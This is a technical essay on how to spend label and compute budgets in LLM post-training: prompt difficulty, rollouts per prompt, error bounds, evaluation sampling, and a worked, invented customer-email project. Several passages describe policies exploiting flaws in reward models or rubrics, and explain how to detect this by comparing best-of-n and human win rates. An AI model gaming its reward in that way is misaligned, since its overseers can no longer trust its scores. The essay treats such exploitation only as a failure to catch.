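Part of this cost is avoidable. Where an automatic check compares only final answers, a prompt on which all the sampled answers agree would give every rollout the same reward, whether that answer is right or wrong, so the developer can set it aside without paying anyone to solve it. Only prompts with conflicting answers are worth sending to an expert, although some will prove useless because all the answers are wrong.

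### When a prompt is too hard

The same mechanism limits how difficult the chosen prompts should be. If the policy solves a prompt 2% of the time, eight rollouts include a success only 15% of the time, and 64 rollouts do so 73% of the time. A prompt it never solves gives no signal at any group size. GSM8K consists of grade-school problems, so these models could sometimes solve even its hardest tenth. A model might never solve any of the hardest tenth of a pool of research problems, in which case a random set would work better.

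Buyers of reinforcement-learning tasks seem to select them by pass rate. Several people told Barber and Denain that they want a pass rate of at least 2 to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. One suggested dropping a task once its pass rate reaches about 70%. A task with a pass rate of zero may be impossible or have a broken grader, so one founder wanted another annotator to solve such a task without help before accepting it. Keeping some unsolved tasks can still make sense, because the policy may begin to solve them after training on easier ones.

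A sensible target is therefore the hardest prompts that the policy sometimes solves when sampled with the group size that training will use. The developer has to measure pass rates again as training goes on, because a policy that solves a prompt 5% of the time today may solve it every time in a month.

### How few prompts are enough

Under some conditions, one prompt is enough for policy optimization. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen maths model on a single problem with a known answer. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems gave the same score, and training on two gave 74.8%.

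The training problem need not be hard. One that worked well was to find the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail. Before training, the model could already do everything but the last step, a cube root, and 57.8% of its answers were 12.7, which is more accurate than the 12.8 in the answer key. Accuracy on the training problem levelled off within 100 steps, but test scores kept rising for more than a thousand steps after that. By then the model's written reasoning on the sail problem had turned into multilingual gibberish with the correct calculation mixed in, while its answers to test problems remained readable.

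It is easy to read too much into this result. The researchers found their best problems by first training on all 1,209 and ranking them by how much accuracy on each one varied, which again requires an answer key for every problem. But the choice of problem hardly mattered, since almost every one they tried raised the score by about 30 points or more. The exceptions were two problems on which the model seldom earned a reward. For some problems, most of the gain may have come from correcting the format of the answers. Rewarding varied output alone, with no check for correctness, raised the score by 27.4 points. These results suggest that the model could already do the mathematics and that training mainly got it to do so reliably. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) supports that reading, reporting that single-example training worked for Qwen and Llama models on tasks they were already good at but brought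 minimal improvement on difficult logic puzzles.

Using one prompt doesn't save compute either. Each step drew 1,024 rollouts on the same problem, so the model had produced about 1.4 million rollouts before it began to overfit.

In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) kept the total amount of training fixed and varied the number of different maths problems. Using each problem up to 25 times made no significant difference to the final score, but using each one 100 times caused overfitting. A team that planned a single pass over 10,000 problems could instead make 25 passes over 400. At $30 per answer key, that would save $288,000.

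The 400 problems should still cover everything the developer cares about. Tan and colleagues chose their smaller sets to match the full set's mix of difficulty. Training on mathematics brought only marginal gains on code and science questions, and larger models got worse at logic puzzles. A developer with 20 kinds of task would do better to buy a few hundred prompts of each kind than thousands of one kind.

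### A bound on the error from prompts and rollouts

These experiments don't give a formula for trading prompts against rollouts. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, derive one from a bound on estimation error. Suppose a developer measures a policy's reward, minus the KL penalty, on $n$ prompts with $K$ rollouts each. The bound limits how far this measurement can be from the value the developer really wants, which is the average over all prompts under the true reward. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap is no larger than

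$$\underbrace{\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt K}\right)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}}\,(1+2\beta\tau)}_{\text{sampling}}\;+\;\underbrace{C\sqrt{L}}_{\text{reward shift}}\;+\;\underbrace{\beta\,\mathbb{E}\,\big|\ell-\ell^{\tau}\big|}_{\text{clipping}}.$$

The sampling error comes from having a finite number of prompts and rollouts. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, $\beta$ is the coefficient of the KL penalty, and $\tau$ limits each rollout's contribution to that penalty. With 1,000 prompts, eight rollouts per prompt, $\beta = 0.01$ and $\tau = 10$, the sampling error is at most 0.076 at 95% confidence. Unlimited rollouts on the same prompts would lower this bound only to 0.056, because the error from having a limited number of prompts would remain. Doubling the number of prompts would lower it to 0.054.

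Reward shift enters through two quantities. $L$ is the reward model's average squared error on the kind of answers it was trained on, and $C$ measures how far the current policy's answers have moved away from those:

$$C = \sqrt{1+\chi^2(D_\theta\,\|\,D_{\text{train}})}.$$

Here $D_\theta$ is the distribution of prompts and answers that the policy produces, $D_{\text{train}}$ is the distribution behind the preference labels, and $\chi^2$ is a measure of the difference between them that is zero when they match. $C$ is then 1, and it grows quickly when the policy favours answers that were rare among the labelled ones. Suppose long, polished answers made up 10% of the labelled data but make up 90% of what the policy now writes, and nothing else has changed. Then

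$$C = \sqrt{0.1\times 9^2 + 0.9\times\left(\tfrac{1}{9}\right)^2} \approx 2.85.$$

A reward model with a typical error of 0.1 on its training data could have an average error as high as 0.28 on the policy's answers, nearly four times the sampling error above. More prompts wouldn't reduce this error, but fresh comparisons of the current policy's answers would, because they bring $D_{\text{train}}$ closer to $D_\theta$. This is a formal argument for online collection. Tang and colleagues also split $C$ into a factor for prompts and a factor for answers. The prompt factor is 1 if annotators judge answers to the same mix of prompts that the policy is trained on, which a developer can easily arrange. With a correct answer key and a reliable check, $L$ is close to zero, and so is the whole term.

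Developers often clip extreme values of $\ell$, the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference. The clipped value, $\ell^\tau$, stays between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. A low limit reduces noise but changes the penalty, which causes a clipping error that more data cannot remove. With 1,000 prompts and eight rollouts each, the bound is tightest when clipping affects about 13% of rollouts, and this share falls as the data grow.

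### How many rollouts per prompt

The rules for rollouts come from the sampling error alone. Leaving out constants, it is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{nK}}.$$

If every rollout costs the same and prompts are free, the budget fixes the product $nK$ and therefore the second term. The first term is smallest when $n$ is as large as possible, so the best plan is to use as many prompts as the budget allows, with one rollout each.

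If each new prompt costs $c_P$ and each rollout $c_R$, a budget $B$ buys $n = B/(c_P + Kc_R)$ prompts. Substituting this and setting the derivative with respect to $K$ to zero gives $K^{3/2} = c_P/c_R$, or

$$K^* = \max\left\{1,\ \left(\frac{c_P}{c_R}\right)^{2/3}\right\}.$$

Tang and colleagues use $c_P$ for the computing cost of processing the prompt's tokens once, before the model begins to answer, and $c_R$ for the computing cost of generating one answer. The algebra is the same if $c_P$ also includes human work. For example, if a rubric costs $5 and generating an answer costs $0.01, the ratio is 500 and $K^* = 500^{2/3} \approx 63$.

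A second rule uses measured variation instead of worst-case ranges:

$$K^* \approx \max\left\{1,\ \sqrt{\frac{c_P}{c_R}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rollout}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}}\right\}.$$

$\sigma^2_{\text{rollout}}$ is the average variance among rollouts for the same prompt, and $\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}$ is the variance of the average score between prompts. Extra rollouts per prompt are worthwhile when their scores vary widely and prompts have similar averages, but they are wasted when rollouts for the same prompt nearly always score alike. For a pass-or-fail check with pass rates spread evenly from 0 to 100% and no KL penalty, $\sigma^2_{\text{rollout}}$ is 1/6 and $\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}$ is 1/12, a ratio of 2. The table applies both rules to that case.

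| Prompt and rollout | Cost ratio | $K^*$, first rule | $K^*$, variance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.02 model-written rubric, $0.01 rollout | 2 | 1.6 | 2 |
| $5 rubric, $0.01 rollout | 500 | 63 | 32 |
| $29.50 clinician's rubric, $0.01 rollout | 2,950 | 206 | 77 |
| $1,000 agent task, $7.50 rollout | 133 | 26 | 16 |

The last row uses the cost that Mechanize projected for a rollout of 500,000 tokens at $15 per million.

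The number of rollouts per prompt needn't be exact, because the error bound changes slowly near the optimum. With the $5 rubric, 16 rollouts per prompt give a bound only 6% higher than 63 do, eight give one 14% higher, and a single rollout gives one 68% higher. The rollouts can also be spread over several passes through the data, since an expert's rubric can be reused each time. Eight passes with eight rollouts each give 64 per prompt, although the bound assumes a fixed policy and the policy changes during training.

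A larger problem is that the bound concerns how accurately a developer can measure a policy, not how much the policy learns. In GRPO, with one rollout per prompt, the group's mean is that rollout's own reward, so its advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing. The "one rollout" rule is therefore unusable with GRPO, whatever the costs. Preference labels enter the bound only through $C$ and $L$, and the paper derives no rule for how many to buy.

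Research on GRPO itself gives higher numbers. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calculates how much of a very large group's learning signal a smaller group captures. For a prompt with a 50% pass rate, eight rollouts capture 93% and 11 capture 95%. At a 5% pass rate, eight capture only 54%, and reaching 95% takes 69. A developer who buys hard prompts should therefore budget more rollouts for them than for other prompts. Very small groups also hurt performance in *Search-E1* (2026), which trained a 3-billion-parameter model to use a search engine and found that cutting the group from five rollouts to three lowered the score by 0.9 points.

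*IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested how best to divide a fixed budget of rollouts between rollouts per problem (the group size), problems per batch and training steps, in experiments that took about 120,000 GPU-hours. The best number of rollouts per problem rose with the budget and then levelled off. On problems that the model initially solved 30 to 60% of the time, it levelled off at 512, and 2,048 did no better. On problems the model initially solved at most 6% of the time, it levelled off earlier, at a smaller number. The number of problems per batch mattered little.

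Cheng and colleagues' results only appear to contradict the one-rollout rule, because they apply to a different situation. The team trained on fixed sets of 5,000 to 6,000 problems, so additional computing could be used only for more rollouts or more passes, not for new prompts. A developer who has spent the whole annotation budget faces the same limit. For a developer who still has money for experts, the levelling-off suggests spending the next dollar on new prompts once larger groups stop improving the policy.

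## A worked budget, from pilot to final evaluation

A parcel company has $60,000 to turn an open base model with 8 billion parameters into an assistant that answers customers' emails. The project is invented, but some of its numbers come from real projects. Most emails are about late or missing parcels. About 2% are dangerous to get wrong, such as a report of a leaking battery or a request for another customer's address. The company has 100,000 old emails to use as prompts, so it pays only for answers, judgements, rubrics and computing.

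In the tables, "measured" means that someone measured the number in another project, and "assumed" means that it is a guess.

| Item | Price | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of two answers | $1.50 | Measured: Banerjee and colleagues' range is $1.30 to $1.55 |
| Demonstration | $3.00 | Assumed: twice the price of a comparison, the top of the range that *Balancing the Budget* estimates for human labels |
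| Rubric | $10.00 | Assumed: the 17.7 minutes that clinicians took, at $26 an hour plus 30% for fees |
| Reading one answer and marking it good or bad | $0.50 | Assumed: a third of a comparison |

### Reserving labels for evaluation

The company sets aside money for testing before it buys any training data. More training data always looks useful, so a team that buys it first may have too little left to tell whether the training worked. The company also removes the test emails from the training pool.

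The final test compares the finished model with an open assistant that the company could use for free. For a win rate $p$ from $n$ independent comparisons, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 1,000 comparisons and a win rate near 50%, that is 3.1 points either way. Halving it would take 4,000 comparisons.

The company then has to divide the 1,000 comparisons between common and dangerous emails. Neyman's allocation rule, which dates from 1934, gives the division that measures the overall average most precisely. Let $W_h$ be the share of emails in group $h$, $S_h$ the standard deviation of the results in that group, and $c_h$ the price of a label. In the version that Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, give for unequal prices,

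$$n_h \propto \frac{W_h S_h}{\sqrt{c_h}}.$$

This is the equal-gain rule applied to testing. The variance of the average is roughly the sum of $W_h^2S_h^2/n_h$ over the groups, so one more label in a group lowers it by about $W_h^2S_h^2/n_h^2$. Dividing this reduction by the label's price and setting the result equal across groups gives the formula.

If results vary equally in both groups and every comparison costs the same, the rule assigns 980 comparisons to common emails and 20 to dangerous ones. Twenty comparisons measure a win rate only to within 22 points, which hardly affects the average but is too imprecise to judge safety. Suppose the new model wins 60% of comparisons on common emails and only 20% on dangerous ones. Its average is 59.2%, just 0.8 points lower than if it won 60% on both. Measuring the average that precisely would take about 15,000 comparisons, so the average from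 these 1,000 can't reveal the failure.

The company can fix this by giving dangerous emails more weight in the average. If it counts each one as 20 times as important as a common email, their total weight rises from 0.02 to 0.4. No formula supplies the factor of 20, so the company has to judge the harm itself. Under Neyman's rule, common emails then get 710 comparisons and dangerous ones 290, which the company rounds to 700 and 300. The margin is 3.7 points for common emails and 5.7 for dangerous ones, while the margin for the ordinary average grows only from 3.1 to 3.6.

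A win also doesn't show that an answer is safe, because both models might give away the customer's address. So annotators mark each of the new model's answers to dangerous emails as acceptable or not. If all 300 are acceptable, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate on such emails is below about 1%, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. Using a model to find dangerous emails among the 100,000 old ones costs about $100, but the test won't cover any type the model misses.

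The company could instead run a small pilot to estimate $S_h$, then divide the remaining labels by Neyman's rule, as *Position* (2025) proposes for dividing a model's test runs among questions. This is risky when failures are rare. If the model mishandles 5% of dangerous emails, a pilot of 20 such emails has a 36% chance of finding no failures. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, so the rule assigns no more labels to the group that matters most. Morikawa and colleagues found that rules of this kind could be more than ten times less accurate when the pilot was too small. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a result that a small pilot can make Neyman's rule worse than an equal division. The company avoids this problem by fixing the 700 and 300 in advance.

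Automatic scores can make the 700 common comparisons more informative. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) drew small samples from released human judgements to see how well they recovered the full result. They sorted answer pairs into ten bands by a judge model's score and sampled the same fraction of each. On three preference datasets, sampling without the bands raised the squared error by 7 to 62%.

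It was less reliable to give more labels to bands where the scores suggested uncertainty. In tests of whether cited sources supported 19 systems' answers, the effect on squared error ranged from a 50% reduction to a 72% increase. In the worst case, the scorer was almost certain about a band in which people accepted only 77% of answers. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) had better results on a knowledge benchmark, where the error was about 84% of that of plain random sampling under an approximate Neyman rule and 91% under proportional allocation. On 700 comparisons, that difference is worth about $80, too little to justify the risk, so the company takes the same fraction of each band.

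The margins also assume that annotators' habits don't matter. If five people judge everything, one person with unusual taste affects a fifth of the results. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), accounting for such habits raised the best number of raters per item on toxicity data from 9 to 20. The company can't afford 20 raters per item, but it buys two extra judgements on each dangerous pair and spreads the common pairs over many annotators.

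### The spending plan

| Round | Purchase | Cost | Reason | Basis for the quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve | 1,000 final comparisons and 600 repeat judgements | $2,400 | Show whether the finished model is better and safe | Calculated from the margin; repeats assumed |
| Reserve | 400 comparisons and 800 readings after each of rounds 1 to 3 | $3,000 | Find the stage that is short | Assumed |
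| 1 | 500 demonstrations | $1,500 | Teach the form of a good reply | Assumed |
| 2 | 500 demonstrations | $1,500 | Cover topics that round 1 missed | Assumed |
| 2 | 3,000 comparisons | $4,500 | Train a first reward model | Measured: Gao and colleagues' reward models did little better than chance below about 2,000 |
| 2 | 100 rubrics | $1,000 | Check that a judge model can apply them | Assumed |
| 3 | 5,000 demonstrations | $15,000 | Cover the full range of emails | Measured ratio of one demonstration to three comparisons over the whole plan |
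| 3 | 9,000 comparisons | $13,500 | Improve the reward model | Same ratio |
| 3 | 400 rubrics | $4,000 | Give the policy prompts with exact rules, such as refund limits | Assumed |
| 4 | 6,000 comparisons of the current policy's answers | $9,000 | Replace labels that have gone out of date | Same ratio; timing assumed |
| All | 1,150 GPU-hours at $4, including model-made labels | $4,600 | Sampling and training | Assumed |
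| Total | | $60,000 | | |

The plan buys 6,000 demonstrations and 18,000 training comparisons. Demonstrations make up 25% of the items, the SFT share that *Balancing the Budget* suggests for large budgets, but 40% of the money because each costs twice as much as a comparison. The total of 24,000 items is slightly more than the 20,000 tested in that paper. A sweep on a small model with public data could check the ratio for a few dollars of computing.

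In round 3, the company buys the demonstrations and retrains the model before collecting any comparisons. Otherwise it would spend $13,500 on comparing answers from a model it is about to replace.

### Four tests for the short stage

After each round, the company takes 50 emails and samples 15 answers to each from the SFT model. From round 2, it also samples one answer to each from the policy after a policy-optimization run. People mark every answer good or bad, which gives three shares:

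- $C$, the share of emails with at least one good answer among the 15.
- $S$, the share for which the reward model's highest-scoring answer is good.
- $T$, the share for which the optimized policy's single answer is good.

To measure $S$, the company uses best-of-$n$ sampling with $n = 15$. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) used it because it separates the quality of a reward model from the quality of the training that follows. The optimized policy's remaining failures then divide into three parts:

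$$1 - T = (1-C) + (C-S) + (S-T).$$

If $1-C$ is large, the model rarely produces a good answer, so the company should buy demonstrations. A single email with no good answer is weak evidence, because an answer type with a 5% chance of appearing is missing from 15 samples 46% of the time. Twenty such emails are much stronger evidence, especially if they share a topic. For doubtful emails, one large sample is better than several small ones. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), one evaluation with 128 samples identified hard prompts more consistently than a rule requiring four separate blocks of 32 to agree.

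The same samples show whether GRPO has anything to learn from. If $c$ of $n$ sampled answers are good, the estimated chance that a group of $k$ contains at least one good answer is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

If 2 of 15 answers are good, a group of eight drawn from them has an 80% chance of containing at least one good answer. Kang and colleagues recommend using this measure to choose an SFT checkpoint. With 64 attempts, its rank correlation with the final results was 0.92 to 0.98, compared with 0.69 to 0.78 for ordinary accuracy. They tested it only on mathematics, where good answers are much easier to define.

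If $C$ is high but $S$ is much lower, good answers exist but the reward model doesn't pick them. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan et al., 2025) calls $C-S$ the generation-verification gap. The usual remedy is to buy preference labels. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) gives a simple estimate of how much a better scorer helps. If quality and scores follow normal distributions with correlation $\rho$, best-of-$n$ achieves a fraction $\rho$ of the gain from a perfect scorer. With 15 answers, a perfect scorer gains 1.74 standard deviations of quality, and one with a correlation of 0.5 gains 0.87.

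Real reward models can do worse than this because their mistakes aren't random. Liu and colleagues warn in their statistical survey that a larger $n$ makes it easier to find an answer that exploits a flaw in the reward model. The company can check for this by comparing the best of 4 with the best of 15. If the best-of-15 answers score higher but people like them less, the reward model already has a flaw that training would exploit.

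Some of the gap may close without new labels. On reasoning and mathematics tasks, Saad-Falcon and colleagues combined many imperfect scorers, weighted by their estimated accuracy, and improved on a plain average of the scores by 17.1%. Rubrics need a separate check, because a bad rubric won't improve with more comparisons. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) recommends measuring selection error, which is how often a scorer prefers the worse of two answers, before training. A scorer that looked only at the final decision had an error of 50.4%, no better than chance, because good and bad explanations both ended in the right decision. The company would have to rewrite such a rubric.

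A large $S-T$ means the reward model can find good answers but the trained policy rarely produces them. More prompts or more compute may help, although some gap is normal. Hou and colleagues found that gains from policy training lagged considerably behind best-of-$n$ gains with the same reward model. A good best-of-$n$ result also doesn't guarantee good training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is optimal for best-of-$n$ but can be worse for training a policy than an inaccurate one. This is because best-of-$n$ only requires the answers to be ranked correctly, while training also depends on how far apart their scores are.

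The company looks at the win rate during training to choose between buying more prompts and more computing. If the win rate is still rising when the run ends, a longer run is the cheapest fix. If it has levelled off, the company trains another policy on half the prompts. If that policy is clearly worse, this suggests that more prompts would help.

The fourth test uses the 400 comparisons. If the reward model's score rises while the human win rate falls, the policy is exploiting the reward model, and the company should label fresh answers from the current policy. When two win rates come from separate sets of 400 comparisons, a difference of less than about seven percentage points could plausibly be due to chance, so the company should recheck a smaller fall before buying more labels.

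The same problem can arise with rubrics. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write stories with a fixed rubric. Its training reward rose almost to the maximum, but its win rate against the original model soon stopped improving. Their remedy needs no new labels. A frozen copy of the original model compares answers on one criterion at a time, and training adds a new criterion every 100 steps, with half the weight on the newest. This raised the win rate, as judged by another model, from 57.5% to 73.9%. People preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time. A team that scores answers with rubrics should try this before paying for new labels, though it may help less with refund rules than with stories.

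### Moving money between rounds

The project now needs some results, all of them invented:

| After round | At least one good answer, $C$ | Reward model picks a good one, $S$ | Policy gives a good one, $T$ | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | No reward model yet | No optimized policy yet | 30 points, no good answer |
| 2 | 92% | 62% | 54% | 30 points, good answers not picked |
| 3 | 94% | 86% | 64% | 22 points, good answers not reached |

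After round 1, 15 of the 50 emails have no good answer, and 11 of those concern customs charges. The company keeps its plan to buy 500 more demonstrations but has writers concentrate on customs.

The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka advises adding preference tuning only to fix a measured failure that shows up well when answers are compared in pairs. If the SFT model had passed every check after round 1, the company could have stopped there and kept most of its budget. Here annotators can easily tell a clear reply from a vague one, so the company goes ahead with the comparisons.

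After round 2, the reward model misses a good answer on 30% of emails. The test used only 50 emails, so the standard error is 6.5 points. The problem is real, but its size is uncertain. The company cuts the next purchase of demonstrations from 5,000 to 2,500 and spends the $7,500 saved on 5,000 more comparisons. It cuts no further because its rule, also assumed, is to move at most half of any budget line after one test.

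After round 3, the reward model is good but the policy lags behind it. The win rate has levelled off, and a policy trained on half the rubrics does clearly worse. The company moves $3,000 of the $9,000 for round 4 to 300 more rubrics and spends the rest on 4,000 fresh comparisons.

| Label | Planned | Bought |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 6,000 for $18,000 | 3,500 for $10,500 |
| Training comparisons | 18,000 for $27,000 | 21,000 for $31,500 |
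| Rubrics | 500 for $5,000 | 800 for $8,000 |

The company fixes any cheap, specific problem first, even when another gap is larger. A hundred demonstrations about customs cost $300 and might close most of an eight-point gap, while closing a 30-point gap might take thousands of comparisons. Comparing the gain per dollar from each pilot would be more direct, but 400 comparisons are too few to rank the gains, which would probably be only a few points of win rate each.

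In the final test, the company runs every model on the same emails. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) recommends analysing results question by question and correcting for the number of comparisons. For three models and three win rates, a standard correction widens the margin from 3.1 to 3.8 points. Raschka also warns that an overall score can hide a loss of correctness, so the company reports factual errors and needless refusals separately. It also reports results on dangerous emails separately and won't release a model that fails on them, whatever its average.

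### The same plan with $1,000 or with expert writers

A smaller company might have $1,000 and pay the same prices. A specialist firm might have $60,000 but need experts, at $100 per demonstration and $10 per comparison. The comparison price is within Lambert's range, and the demonstration price assumes the tenfold ratio. The firm pays $30 per rubric, close to the estimate for clinicians, and an assumed $3 per reading. All the quantities in the table are assumed.

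| Purchase | $1,000, ordinary writers | $60,000, expert writers |
|---|---|---|
| Final test | 100 comparisons, $150 | 600 comparisons, $6,000 |
| Checks along the way | 160 readings, $80 | 400 comparisons and 400 readings, $5,200 |
| Demonstrations | 250, $750 | 150, $15,000 |
| Human comparisons for training | None | 2,500, $25,000 |
| Rubrics | None | 200, $6,000 |
| Model-made labels and computing | $20 | $2,800 |

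With $1,000, all the human training labels are demonstrations, since SFT alone usually does best below about 1,000 examples. The company can also buy 10,000 model-made preference labels for about $11 and keep the resulting model only if it does better. The final test is weak. *SFT-TA* (2025), a study of automated text analysis, calculated that 100 pairs can reliably distinguish a 50% win rate only from one of about 70%. If 32 of the readings are of dangerous emails and show no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 9%, so at this budget the company should have its staff answer those emails.

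The firm uses its expert budget to buy 50 demonstrations in each of the first three rounds. After that, it buys another only if testing still turns up emails with no good answer, because each demonstration costs as much as ten comparisons. The exact split may matter less here, since Wang and colleagues generally found a wider range of good splits when demonstrations cost more. The 2,500 comparisons are barely above the number at which Gao and colleagues' reward models began to work, so the firm should start from a public reward model instead of training one from scratch.

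Experts could also edit the best of 15 sampled answers instead of writing from scratch. If an edit took a quarter of the time, the same $15,000 would buy 600 demonstrations instead of 150. Each edit would also provide a preference pair at no extra cost, with the edited answer preferred over the original. This works only when the best sampled answer is worth editing, so experts should still write the first 50 demonstrations from scratch.
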